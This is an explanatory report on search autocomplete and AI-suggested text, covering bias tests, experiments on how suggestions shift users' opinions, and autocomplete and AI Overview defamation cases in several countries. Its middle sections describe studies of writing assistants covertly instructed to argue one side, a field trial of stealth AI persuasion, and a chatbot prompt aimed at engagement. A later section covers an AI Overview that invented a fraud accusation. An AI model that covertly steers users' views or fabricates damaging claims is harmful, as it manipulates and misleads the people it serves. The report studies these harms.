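Chatbot users usually ask for a story, a job reference or an explanation rather than typing only "Why are gay women", and they get a much longer answer than the 20 tokens Leidinger and Rogers had for each prompt. With so little text, Leidinger and Rogers could not tell whether a reply that opened with a stereotype went on to reject it, or whether one that opened with a warning went on to list several stereotypes.

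Short tests may not even identify the better model. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three artificial tests of gender bias with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises. Of seven models, the one that seemed least biased in an artificial test was the least biased in the realistic task only as often as chance would predict.

Small changes in wording can also alter the results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. With a clear instruction added to a stereotype test, one of five reward models reversed its preference between stereotypes and unrelated sentences.

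Current commercial models are still sensitive to wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate places on qualities such as intelligence. In one version of the test, reversing the rating scale raised its refusals to rate intelligence from 10 to 61 percent. The model's overall bias score was close to zero because it rated nearly everywhere at about 5 out of 10. But under almost every wording, it tended to give lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality.

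## Do suggestions change what people think and ask?

Suggestions affect what people search for next, at least when they have no exact query in mind. Experiments with AI writing assistants show that suggested text can also shift opinions slightly. There is much less evidence that search suggestions change opinions, or that suggestions of any kind change behaviour such as voting.

These differences matter because much moderation assumes that suggestions influence users. Google's rules on election and health claims would do little good if suggestions had no effect on users. But an insult beside someone's name may hurt that person even if no user believes it.

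### When people use suggestions

Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues analysed Bing's query logs in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*. Users were most likely to pick a suggestion after typing about half of their query, especially at the end of a word. For example, someone looking for "millbrook bus times" would typically pick a suggestion just after typing "millbrook".

Users picked lower-ranked suggestions much less often than higher ones. But search engines are designed to put the most likely query first, so the top suggestion is often the one the user already wanted. Click counts alone can't show whether users chose a suggestion because of its position or because it matched what they meant to search for.

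They also don't show whether a suggestion changed what anyone searched for. According to *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026), people use suggestions mainly to save time or when they are less sure what they need. A suggestion can redirect the search of someone who is less sure, but it only saves typing for someone using it to save time.

### Do negative suggestions attract clicks?

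Experiments can separate these effects because the researchers choose what each participant sees. *America's Digital Shield* (2023), Epstein's testimony to the United States Senate, included a draft report of five experiments on search suggestions. A journal published a version the following year, which is listed in dblp's *Computers in Human Behavior, Volume 160* (2024). Epstein is a psychologist who has long accused Google of shifting elections.

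In the first experiment, 609 online workers saw lists of suggestions for the two main vice-presidential candidates of 2016, Tim Kaine and Mike Pence. They picked one suggestion from each list or typed their own. Each candidate had one list with "scandal" after his name and another with "office" in its place. Participants chose "scandal" 5.8 times as often as "office". Liberals chose "scandal" 54 percent of the time for Pence, a conservative, but only 22 percent of the time for Kaine, a liberal, so their existing views also affected what they chose.

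The second experiment, with 1,126 people, randomly placed "scandal" in one of four positions on the list. People chose it nearly half the time when it came first and less often when it was lower. They still chose it 45 percent of the time on average across all four positions, so position probably made only a modest difference for such an eye-catching word.

The fourth experiment tested 302 people with lists of different lengths. Each list contained one strongly negative word, "execution" or "racism", among neutral and pleasant ones.

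| Suggestions in the list | Chose the negative one | Expected from random choice | Typed their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 39% | 20% | 25% |
| 8 | 23% | 11% | 16% |

The negative word drew a larger share of clicks in shorter lists. So a filter that removes most of a list but misses one harmful suggestion may lead more people to click that suggestion. This is another reason to drop the whole list when several candidates are bad.

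The researchers asked these participants to choose even though none of them was looking for anything, and "scandal" is more interesting than "office". Someone who needed the address of Kaine's office would probably have ignored it. The experiments are good evidence that suggestions can steer an undecided search, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Epstein cites an estimate that people click on a suggestion in about 23 percent of searches, and many of those clicks probably just save typing.

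### Did suggestions change votes?

Epstein's fifth experiment used the 2010 Australian election because its 340 American participants were unlikely to have opinions about the main candidates, Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard. Participants read a short paragraph about each candidate and said whom they would vote for. Most then had to click one of four suggestions about one candidate. A positive suggestion led to search results that put the pages most favourable to that candidate first, and a negative one led to the same results in reverse order. Participants could read for up to 15 minutes before voting again. A comparison group saw slanted results without suggestions.

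| Suggestions shown | People | Change in votes for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None, results favour the candidate | 83 | +39.6% |
| Four positive | 91 | +48.9% |
| Four negative | 82 | −40.5% |
| Three positive, one negative | 84 | −7.5% |

One negative suggestion roughly cancelled out three positive ones, because 45 percent of people who saw it clicked it. But slanted results shifted votes by a similar amount without any suggestions, so the order of the results is enough to explain the changes. Because no group saw suggestions followed by balanced results, the experiment can't show whether reading a suggestion changes an opinion. Real search results may also be less one-sided, since a search for a politician's name and "scandal" might bring up an article that clears them.

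The percentages also make the shift look larger than it was, because they measure the increase relative to the candidate's initial supporters rather than the whole group. A rise of 48.9 percent fits an increase from 45 supporters to 67 in the group of 91, a net gain of 22 people, or 24 percent of the group.

Epstein adds 39.6 to 48.9 and concludes that suggestions could turn an even split among undecided voters into more than 90 to 10. Adding them makes little sense because the 39.6 comes from the group that saw no suggestions. An increase of 48.9 percent from an even split gives about 74 to 26.

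In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig criticised Epstein and Robertson's use of the same measure in an earlier study of search results. She objected that it adds up shifts towards different candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. In the study's most realistic experiment, in India just before an election, the measure was 10.6 percent, but Zweig calculated that only 2 to 4 percent of all participants had shifted towards the favoured candidate. The Indian participants knew the candidates, which probably made them harder to influence.

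Epstein estimates that biased suggestions and results together might have shifted between 1.48 million and 2 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. An experiment on people who had barely heard of the candidates can't support such an estimate for an election in which nearly everyone knew both. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) later found that shifts in opinions and voting preferences can grow when people see similarly biased online content several times. But participants in the Australian experiment only said how they would vote, which is weak evidence about what people do in a real election.

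### Writing assistants that take sides

The evidence on attitudes is better for AI writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a user's sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested text whenever they paused. Following hidden instructions, it argued to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

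People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the side its suggestions supported in any given sentence. They still did much of the writing themselves, composing 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and accepting only 11.5 percent of sentences whole. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but it remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

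In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of participants whose assistant had suggested text in favor of social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Both assistants had a small effect, shifting opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The average person who had used an assistant was closer to the view in its suggestions than about 58 percent of the control group.

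Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the assistants strongly one-sided to find out what such a tool could do. They didn't measure opinions before the task because they worried that people would then stick to what they had said.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, an AI assistant's suggestions favoured standardised tests in schools. People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words shifted. Reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing had less effect than using the assistant, so the arguments alone don't explain the result.

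In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on logs from 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 people as they watched replays of their own sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then judged and developed the AI's idea instead of looking for their own, yet felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. Topics in the suggestions also tended to appear in the finished essays, even in parts the writers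 had typed themselves. Some of that overlap may occur because the assistant continues the writer's text and may raise a topic the writer was about to reach anyway.

Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies, so a replication by an independent team would add more than another experiment from the same group. The results are still fairly strong evidence that suggestions change attitudes in the short term, and stronger evidence that they change what people write.

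Writing assistance can also affect readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from leading AI models. Another 11,091 people judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones the AI had helped with. The AI's help distorted readers' impressions of the writers and of what the writers believed.

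### Did warnings reduce the effect?

Warnings did not protect people in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. The researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Both groups' views shifted about as much as those of people who had received no warning.

People seldom notice the bias on their own. In the 2023 study, only 30 percent of users noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when they contradicted the user's views, and 10 percent noticed when they matched. Williams-Ceci thinks a warning might work if it appeared beside each suggestion as people write, but her team has not tested this. For now, a general notice that suggestions may be biased looks like a poor substitute for fixing them.

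### Does the effect survive everyday use?

The writing experiments measured opinions soon after a single session in which everyone had to write about the subject on which the assistant was biased. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment published in November 2026, found much less influence over a longer period. An AI assistant covertly argued an assigned side on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Of the 3,160 participants, 1,422 were in the group with the covert persuader.

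Only 44 percent of that group ever had a conversation in which the assistant argued its side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person. Even if each person reached had moved by a fifth of a standard deviation, the group's average would have moved by less than a tenth. The conversations may therefore have affected the people who had them, but the result suggests that covert persuasion on one subject has little overall effect when people rarely bring that subject up.

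This assistant held conversations and did not complete sentences, so the trial is only indirect evidence about suggestions. Unlike conversations or sentence completions, search suggestions are a few words long, and people usually see them briefly while trying to reach another page. A suggestion such as "why veganism is bad", an example from *From Tool to Teacher* (2026), may frame a question unfairly, but that paper did not measure any change in opinion. An AI-written summary above the search results has more room to persuade, and *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that such summaries affect opinions.

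### Questions that chatbots suggest

Chatbots and AI search tools now often answer a question and then suggest the next one. Unlike with autocomplete, the user hasn't started typing, so the system has to propose something the user may not have considered.

Developers can have very different aims when they instruct models to write these questions. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026) instructs the model to offer three likely questions if the user's intention is unclear, to narrow a broad request, and to broaden a specific one with alternatives or related topics. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) has a model write three to five short queries on the user's behalf. *WaLLM* (2025), which describes a WhatsApp chatbot, instructs the model to write six questions that will make users "want to keep using the chatbot".

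Some systems also use personal details and clicks to choose suggestions. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) describes a model that uses click rates. Its example prompt gives the user's age and interests, an earlier question about losing weight, and a new one about intermittent fasting, then asks for three more questions. Each might be harmless alone, but a series could reinforce an existing eating disorder. Epstein's participants clicked on negative words far more than on neutral ones, so a system that learns only from clicks could also come to suggest more alarming questions.

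There is little direct evidence of how much suggested questions influence people. A developer can see from clicks which suggestions users accept, but not what they would have asked otherwise. The closest experiments used on-screen cues that prompt people to think critically about an AI's answers. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), some of the 20 participants who saw cues said the cues led them to ask follow-up questions or look for the other side of an issue. *MetaCues* (2026) tested cues with 146 people and found no significant effect on the number of queries. The cues may still have changed what people asked, which a count of queries would not show.

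A suggested question can also do harm without changing the user's opinions, because it may lead to a false answer. In a case from Munich, a suggested query led to a false AI-written answer.

### Suggestions shown to children's accounts

The clearest recent evidence of suggestions leading to harmful material comes from TikTok. In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness set up seven British accounts with a stated age of 13, the youngest TikTok allows. Nicolaci da Costa's *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says* reports that the group used factory-reset phones with no search history. Newser's *TikTok search prompts expose teens to adult content* reports that three accounts got sexualised suggestions as soon as the researchers used the search bar, and that all seven reached pornography within a few clicks.

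The researchers had switched on "restricted mode", which is supposed to block sexual content. To Vima's *TikTok under fire for pushing sexual content to kids* reports that some of the explicit terms appeared under "you may like" before the account had searched for anything. The account was new and the phone was clean, so the suggestions can't have reflected what the user had typed or searched for, which is the usual explanation for bad suggestions.

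TikTok said it had acted as soon as it knew of the problem, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. But Global Witness found sexualised suggestions again when it repeated the test in July and August, WJBC reported.

These tests show that the suggestions led a child's account to pornography in a few steps, which is reason enough to suppress them. The tests don't show how many children follow such suggestions or how doing so affects them, because the people tapping were researchers trying to find out where the suggestions led.

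## When is a search suggestion unlawful, and who answers for it?

Courts in Germany and Australia have held Google responsible for damaging suggestions about a person, but only after the person complained and Google failed to act. France's highest civil court has rejected such a claim outright, and a US federal law would probably defeat most claims of this kind.

Judges ask what a reasonable person would understand from a suggestion, and whose statement it is. Claimants do not have to prove that it changed anyone's mind. If a search engine completes "millbrook mayor" with "fraud", the mayor will argue that this accuses her of fraud, while the company will argue that it shows only what other people have searched for. Even if the judge agrees that it is an accusation, the company can argue that its users made it.

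### A German businessman and two words

In May 2010 the founder of a German company selling food supplements and cosmetics, called R.S. in court documents, found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had no connection with Scientology, that nobody had investigated him for fraud, and that no search result linked him to either. He and his company sued for an injunction to stop the suggestions, and he also sought compensation.

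Two courts in Cologne dismissed the claim. The appeal judges thought a sensible user would conclude only that other people had searched for the words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages. Because that was true, they reasoned, R.S. had to tolerate it. The claimants had submitted a survey of the public and wanted the court to commission another from an expert. The judges refused because they considered themselves part of the audience for suggestions and able to judge how an average user would read them.

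Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), overturned that decision in May 2013. In *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), the court reasoned that because Google designs autocomplete to offer helpful combinations, someone who sees "fraud" after a name will expect a connection, or at least think one possible. The suggestions therefore implied "a factual link" between R.S. and the two words, as Jordans (2013) translated the phrase in *German court orders changes to Google search hints*. The vagueness of "fraud" did not matter, because an ordinary reader would understand at least that R.S. had taken advantage of someone in a blameworthy way.

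The judges then classed the suggestions as Google's "own" content because Google's program had analysed people's searches, combined the words and offered the combinations to users. Google therefore could not rely on the legal protections for companies that merely transmit or store other people's material.

Next, the court weighed R.S.'s rights against Google's freedom of expression and freedom to do business, and also considered that users benefit from autocomplete. R.S. prevailed because nobody has to tolerate false factual claims about themselves. At this stage the court had to assume that his account was true, so it never established whether he had any link to Scientology or fraud.

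The court held that Google could be at fault only for failing to take precautions, although this reasoning could have made it liable for every false suggestion from the moment it appeared. The court considered autocomplete a legitimate business and noted that harmful combinations arise only because of what users type. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. Filters might be feasible for some material, such as child pornography, but could not prevent every injury to someone's reputation. A search company therefore has to check a suggestion only once it knows of a violation, and must then also prevent similar violations in future.

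Under this rule, known as notice-based liability, a provider is liable for unlawful content only if it fails to act after being told about it. The rule fits awkwardly with the finding that suggestions are Google's own content, because a newspaper that prints its own false accusation is usually liable even if nobody has complained.

Cheung defends the compromise in *Defaming by Suggestion*. She argues that Google is more than a passive carrier of suggestions but less than their author. Treating it as a carrier would be unfair to people like R.S., and treating it as an author would force it to withdraw autocomplete. She proposes a separate legal category for companies that process other people's words into something new.

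### What the complaint changed

The Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to the appeal court in Cologne, which ruled in April 2014. *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries* (Raab, 2014) reports that R.S. had emailed Google on 4 May 2010 to ask for the removal of "Scientology". Google replied nine days later that the suggestions were automatic and that it could not meet individual requests. The court therefore granted an injunction against that suggestion, but it granted none against "fraud" because Google had removed it quickly. R.S. got no compensation because the judges did not think Google was seriously at fault.

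"Fraud" was arguably the more serious accusation, but under a notice rule the company's response matters more than how serious the accusation is. People who saw "fraud" beside R.S.'s name before Google removed it may have thought less of him, and he had no remedy for that.

Removing one version of a suggestion may not be enough. In another case, Google changed its suggestions after a businessman complained, but the unwanted ones came back when a user typed his name followed by the letter "b". In November 2014, a Cologne court ordered Google to stop this too, according to LHR, the law firm that represented the businessman.

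Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former president and the best-known German claimant, sued Google in 2012 because it completed her name with words such as "escort". Her case was on hold until the R.S. ruling, according to Dispute Resolution Germany's *Federal Supreme Court* (2013). The two sides later settled without a judgment.

Other German claimants have lost. Before the 2013 ruling, a Munich appeal court dismissed an online business directory operator's claim over the suggestions "Betrug" ("fraud") and "Abzocke" ("rip-off"), according to *Rufmord 2.0* (Bahr, 2012). A decade later, the Frankfurt appeal court refused an injunction over autocomplete, according to the title of a journal note, *OLG Frankfurt* (2023). That case concerned the suggestion "bankrott" ("bankrupt") beside a businessman's name.

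A complaint may also need evidence. In a 2023 case about search results, the Federal Court of Justice required people who want an article delisted to show that it is obviously wrong in some significant respect. The search company does not have to investigate. According to *Aktuelle Rechtsentwicklungen bei Suchmaschinen im Jahre 2023* (Meyer and Rempe, 2024), the judges feared that the company would otherwise delist useful articles to save itself the work. If courts applied that standard to suggestions, R.S. would have had to prove that he had no link with Scientology. That is harder than disproving a particular article, because a two-word suggestion contains no dates, events or sources to check.

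### How courts elsewhere decided

Several of the best-known cases outside Germany ended differently or never reached a final answer.

| Case | Suggested beside the name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, R.S. (2014) | "Scientology", "fraud" | Google liable for the word it refused to remove |
| France, Lyonnaise de Garantie (2013) | "crook" | Google not liable |
| Japan, unnamed man (2014) | Words suggesting crimes | Claimant won at first, then lost on appeal |
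| Hong Kong, Yeung (2014) | Criminal gangs | Judge let the case proceed but allowed Google to appeal |
| Australia, Duffy (2017) | "psychic stalker" | Google liable after a complaint |
| Australia, Trkulja (2018) | "criminal", "underworld" | Highest court let the case proceed |

The French decision came a month after the German one. Lyonnaise de Garantie, an insurance company, had objected to "escroc" ("crook") beside its name. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that Google had not intended to make any statement, because the process was automatic and its results unpredictable. The German court had held Google responsible for what its program produced, even though the process was automatic. Austria's Supreme Court took the German view of authorship in OGH (2016), holding that a search company must answer for an algorithm it developed and cannot use the protections that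 Austrian law gives to search engines and to companies that merely transmit other people's material.

Italian courts disagreed. Cheung lists a 2011 judgment in Milan among the cases Google lost, but Dispute Resolution Germany reports that Google won in Italy in March 2013. In Japan, a Tokyo court ruled against Google in April 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in January 2014, so articles from 2013 that list Japan among Google's defeats are out of date.

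In Australia and Hong Kong, the argument has been about who counts as a publisher. Under the common law both inherited from England, anyone who takes part in spreading a defamatory statement can be liable for it. An author or editor is liable even without knowing the statement is defamatory. A newsagent or library can plead innocent dissemination, the defence that it did not know about the statement, had no reason to suspect it and was not careless.

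A search engine fits neither description well. In a 2009 English case about search results that linked a training company to the word "scam", the judge decided that Google was not a publisher, even after it received a complaint. He reasoned that no human had taken part in the search and that Google could not effectively stop the words from appearing. Cheung thinks the judge underestimated how much control Google had.

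Janice Duffy had quarrelled with psychics, who called her a "psychic stalker" online, and Google began suggesting the phrase when people typed her name. Google refused her request to remove the suggestion and the search results that quoted the posts. In 2015 a South Australian judge held that Google was liable once it knew about the material and had failed to remove it within a reasonable time, according to *Google liable for defamation through search and autocomplete features* (Sookman, 2015).

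In answer to the argument that a machine had produced the words, the judge also reasoned that once Google's staff knew about them, they stayed up because of human action or inaction (Deeth Williams Wall, *Automation No Autocomplete Defence*). An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2017. All three judges agreed that Google was a publisher, though one would have accepted another of its defences (Tomlinson, *Case Law, Australia*, 2017). Duffy's award of $115,000 covered the search results as well as the suggestion, so it does not show what the damages for the suggestion alone would have been (New Matilda, *Google Not Feeling So Lucky Over Australian Defamation Case*, 2017).

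Google completed Michael Trkulja's name with phrases such as "criminal" and "melbourne underworld crime", and image searches for Melbourne criminals showed his photograph alongside those of convicted criminals. The court of appeal in Victoria thought he had no real prospect of proving that this material called him a criminal. Australia's highest court, the High Court, unanimously let his case continue in *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018). The judges asked what ordinary reasonable people would understand the material to mean, and pointed out that such people differ widely in education, experience and how suspicious they are.

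The judges left open whether Google was a publisher, as LSJ's *Googling defamation law* notes. In a later case, Google v Defteros, the High Court held that linking to a defamatory article in a search result does not make Google its publisher. Chambers' *High Court rules Google is not a publisher in defamation case* calls this a major win for the company. The ruling probably protects suggestions less than links, because a suggestion's words appear on Google's own page and users can read them without following a link.

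Trkulja's suggestions also show how a lawsuit can add to the problem. In 2012 he had already won $200,000 from Google and $225,000 from Yahoo over search results linking him with organised crime, according to Castelan (2018), in *Case Law, Australia, Trkulja v Google LLC, The return of Trkulja*. Google later showed suggestions such as "v google", "yahoo" and "lawyer" for his name, probably because people were looking up those cases.

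### Does autocomplete only reflect what people type?

Google made this argument most fully in Hong Kong. Albert Yeung, a businessman with a large entertainment company, sued because Google's suggestions connected him with triads, Chinese criminal gangs. Google did not dispute that the words were defamatory. Its lawyer called them "a true representation of user activity" and said Google had not judged whether they were correct, according to the Court of First Instance's judgment in *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (2014).

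The judge, Marlene Ng, was not persuaded, because Google's algorithms measure how popular search terms are, combine them with material from web pages and turn the result into a few keywords, rather than simply showing users every past search. She had also noted in an earlier decision that Google made 516 improvements to its search engine in a single year and sometimes edited results by hand. She found it arguable that Google was a publisher, which was all she had to decide at that stage. She then gave Google permission to appeal because courts in other countries disagreed so much.

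Google also objected that the only people proven to have seen the suggestions were working for Yeung. Anyone suing over autocomplete faces this difficulty because outsiders cannot see how often a suggestion has appeared. Ng thought a court might infer a wider audience from Yeung's fame and how commonly people look up names.

Google's defence is partly right, because most suggestions begin with other people's searches and nobody at Google chose to accuse Yeung or R.S. But an accurate report of what people ask can still imply an accusation. The newspaper headline "Thousands ask whether mayor is a thief" might be correct about how many people asked and still damage the mayor's reputation.

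Autocomplete is also an imperfect record of what people search for. It sometimes suggests phrases nobody has typed, and it omits popular searches that break Google's rules. Those rules have covered disparaging terms beside names since at least 2016, so Google can hardly claim now that it has no control over such combinations.

Suggestions can also increase the popularity they are supposed to measure. Eyes on Ecom Law (2013) points out that the more people search for a rumour, the more likely Google is to suggest it. Users who click on the suggestion out of curiosity, as many of Epstein's participants did with "scandal", add to its popularity, which could help keep it among the suggestions.

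Google's practical argument is stronger. Its lawyer in the Yeung case said that monitoring the process was impossible with billions of searches (Carsten, 2014). The German court accepted much the same point when it rejected a duty to check suggestions in advance. But the argument is much weaker after a complaint, when the company has to examine only one name and a few words. Trkulja wrote to Google in early December 2012, and by mid-January the company had blocked some of the suggestions about him, without admitting that they were unlawful.

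### Why American claimants face a harder task

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services in the United States from liability for other people's content. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, among others, but not for defamation.

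American courts have held since the 1990s that a service keeps its legal protection even after it learns that a user's post is defamatory, so a complaint usually doesn't make the service liable. Duffy could win in Australia because Google knew about the words and left them up. That knowledge would probably not have helped her if she had sued in the United States over the same facts.

Ng's reasoning could encourage search companies to moderate less, because she treated Google's manual editing as a sign that it might be a publisher. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove that incentive, after a New York court held an online service responsible for users' posts because the service moderated its message boards.

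Section 230 covers only information from someone else. A company that helps to create or develop the content, even in part, can lose the protection. A suggestion that repeats a user's query word for word is easier to defend than one that a program assembled or a language model wrote. If an American judge agreed with the German court that suggestions are Google's own content, Section 230 would not protect them. AI-written answers raise the same question of whose content they are.

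The closest well-known American case, O'Kroley v. Fastcase, concerned a search result rather than a suggestion. A man found that Google displayed the words "indecency with a child" just before his name, because its automatic excerpt ran together two unrelated court cases that were listed next to each other. In 2016, an appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only displayed text from someone else's page. As with many suggestions, the accusation came from putting separate pieces of text together, but a judge might treat a suggestion differently because the words may not appear together on any page.

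### Suggestions about groups

R.S., Duffy, Yeung and Trkulja all objected to suggestions about themselves. In 2012, SOS Racisme and other French anti-racism organisations took Google to court in Paris on behalf of a wider public, because it suggested "juif" ("Jewish") beside the names of politicians and other well-known people. The case went to mediation and settled that summer, so the court never decided whether the suggestions were unlawful. According to Kayser-Bril's later account, Google agreed to stop making them.

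Defamation law would have been a poor basis for that case. "Jewish" is not an insult, and it was true of some of the people named. Truth is usually a defence, and R.S. won because the court assumed that the link with Scientology was false. Suggesting "juif" is harmful in context because it presents a person's religion or ancestry as something the public should look into, in a country with a history of antisemitic persecution.

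Suggestions such as "are women evil", by contrast, name nobody. A defamation claimant normally has to show that readers would take the words to be about her, which no individual woman could easily do. Many stereotypes, such as that women are "sensitive", are also too vague to disprove, unlike the claim that R.S. committed fraud.

Notice-based liability makes this harder still, because under the German ruling the duty to act begins when an affected person reports a violation of their own rights. If Google shows a suggestion that insults an entire religion, millions of people could complain, but none of them has a personal claim like R.S.'s. Organisations can complain on a group's behalf, as the French ones did, though their right to sue depends on the country.

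Other laws give groups only partial protection against stereotypes in search suggestions. Discrimination law mainly covers decisions such as who gets a job or a home, and a suggestion isn't a decision of that kind. Several European countries ban incitement to hatred against groups, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is difficult when a program has combined the words. A group that objects to a stereotype therefore depends mostly on the search company's policy and on public pressure to apply it.

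## Does that rule extend to answers written by AI?

In May 2026 a Munich court refused to extend the notice rule for autocomplete suggestions to AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries. The judges treated a false accusation in an overview as Google's own statement. Google plans to appeal, and a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews four days later, though in a trademark case. American courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers text that a language model writes.

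### A suggestion that led to a false answer

In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") when users typed "Verlagshaus24", a name used by a Munich publishing house. On 20 January 2026, a search for the two words produced an AI Overview that began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers what to do about it. Six days later, the same search produced a differently worded overview that also began with "yes" and added that the publisher sent bills based on phone calls that had never happened.

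Google's system had apparently mixed up several companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article, which warned about another business and did not mention the publisher. The first overview accused the publisher of frequently changing its name, but none of the linked pages made that accusation or connected the two companies.

The publisher and a subsidiary had a lawyer email Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a new search still brought up much the same accusations. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The overviews eventually changed, and one version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

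The two companies asked for an interim injunction, a provisional order a court can make without a full trial. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, so it had to act only on an obvious violation, and that the complaint had not shown one. It also submitted customer reviews complaining of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders.

### Why the Munich judges did not apply the 2013 rule

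In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice called autocomplete suggestions Google's own content, but it did not require Google to check them until someone complained. So calling AI Overviews Google's own content could not by itself justify treating them more strictly. In LG München I (2026), the judges explained why they thought AI Overviews differed from autocomplete suggestions.

The judges began with what the user reads. An autocomplete suggestion offers a question, while the overview gave an answer that confirmed the accusation, arranged the material under its own headings and evaluated it in its own words. More important to the judges, the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They attributed those claims to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

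The judges also thought Google could check an overview far more easily than a suggestion. To find out whether "fraud" belonged beside R.S.'s name, Google would have had to investigate R.S. It can check an overview by comparing it with its source pages, without contacting whoever wrote them. That comparison would have exposed the invented link between the publisher and the other business.

Comparing an overview with its sources would not expose an error copied from them. If a newspaper wrongly reported that the mayor of Millbrook had been charged with fraud, an overview repeating the report would match its source. The judgment suggests that Google might be liable for repeating the error too. Some of the accusations against the publisher may have come from customer reviews, and the judges did not accept anonymous reviews as evidence that the accusations were true.

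Another reason was that people need overviews less than they need search engines. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice had limited search engines' liability for the pages they link to, partly because nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines. The Munich judges replied that links already make the mass of information usable, and that an overview is an added convenience. Google claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

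Finally, the judges considered whom else the publisher could sue. Someone defamed on a web page can usually sue its author. Here the accusation first appeared in the overview, so there was no such author. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim whose case needed some investigation would have no effective remedy against anyone. This argument is much weaker when an overview repeats an accusation from a page, because the victim can still sue the page's author.

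The ruling is less clear about accusations that nobody has reported. The judges held Google directly responsible and denied it the protection of a notice-and-takedown procedure, but they remarked that a company might only have to check an overview after a complaint. They did not have to decide this, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's form. They rejected Google's argument that a complaint must reveal an obvious violation. The law firm Grünecker suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this may affect search companies more than the question of whose statement an overview is.

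The publisher asked only for an order to stop, so the court also did not decide whether Google would owe compensation for harm done before a complaint.

### "Users can check the links"

Google argued that users can check the links beside an overview and know not to trust AI-written text blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes a complete and false claim, the newspaper is liable to the person it concerns, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made sense by itself, and the judges found no hint in it that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

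The judges also required Google to support the factual claims that seriously damaged the publisher's reputation, and it could not. This puts a claimant in a much easier position than in the 2023 case about search results, where the claimant had to supply the proof.

The judges classed some of the text, including the phrase about dubious business practices, as opinion. German law strongly protects opinions, even harsh or unreasonable ones. The judges gave this opinion less weight because it rested on false facts and because an algorithm had produced it, so it did not express anybody's conviction. A language model's developer may therefore get less protection for a harsh opinion than a newspaper columnist would for the same words.

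The court banned eight of the ten claims the publisher had objected to. It did not ban the claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because the judges did not think this damaging enough to shift the burden to Google and the publisher's sworn statement had not addressed it. The other claim it did not ban was a conclusion that readers might draw but that neither overview contained.

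By the time of the ruling, Google no longer showed the disputed texts, and it argued that there was nothing left to prohibit. The judges disagreed because Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. A new overview may differ from the last one, so the disappearance of a false claim is weak evidence that it is gone for good. Each violation of the order can cost Google up to €250,000.

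### How far does the Berlin ruling conflict?

The Berlin case was about "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones. When users asked for twins of particular brands, Google's AI Overview and its conversational AI Mode listed companies that sold imitations and linked to their shops. A perfume company asked the court to stop Google from using its trademarks this way, and the court refused (LG Berlin II, 2026).

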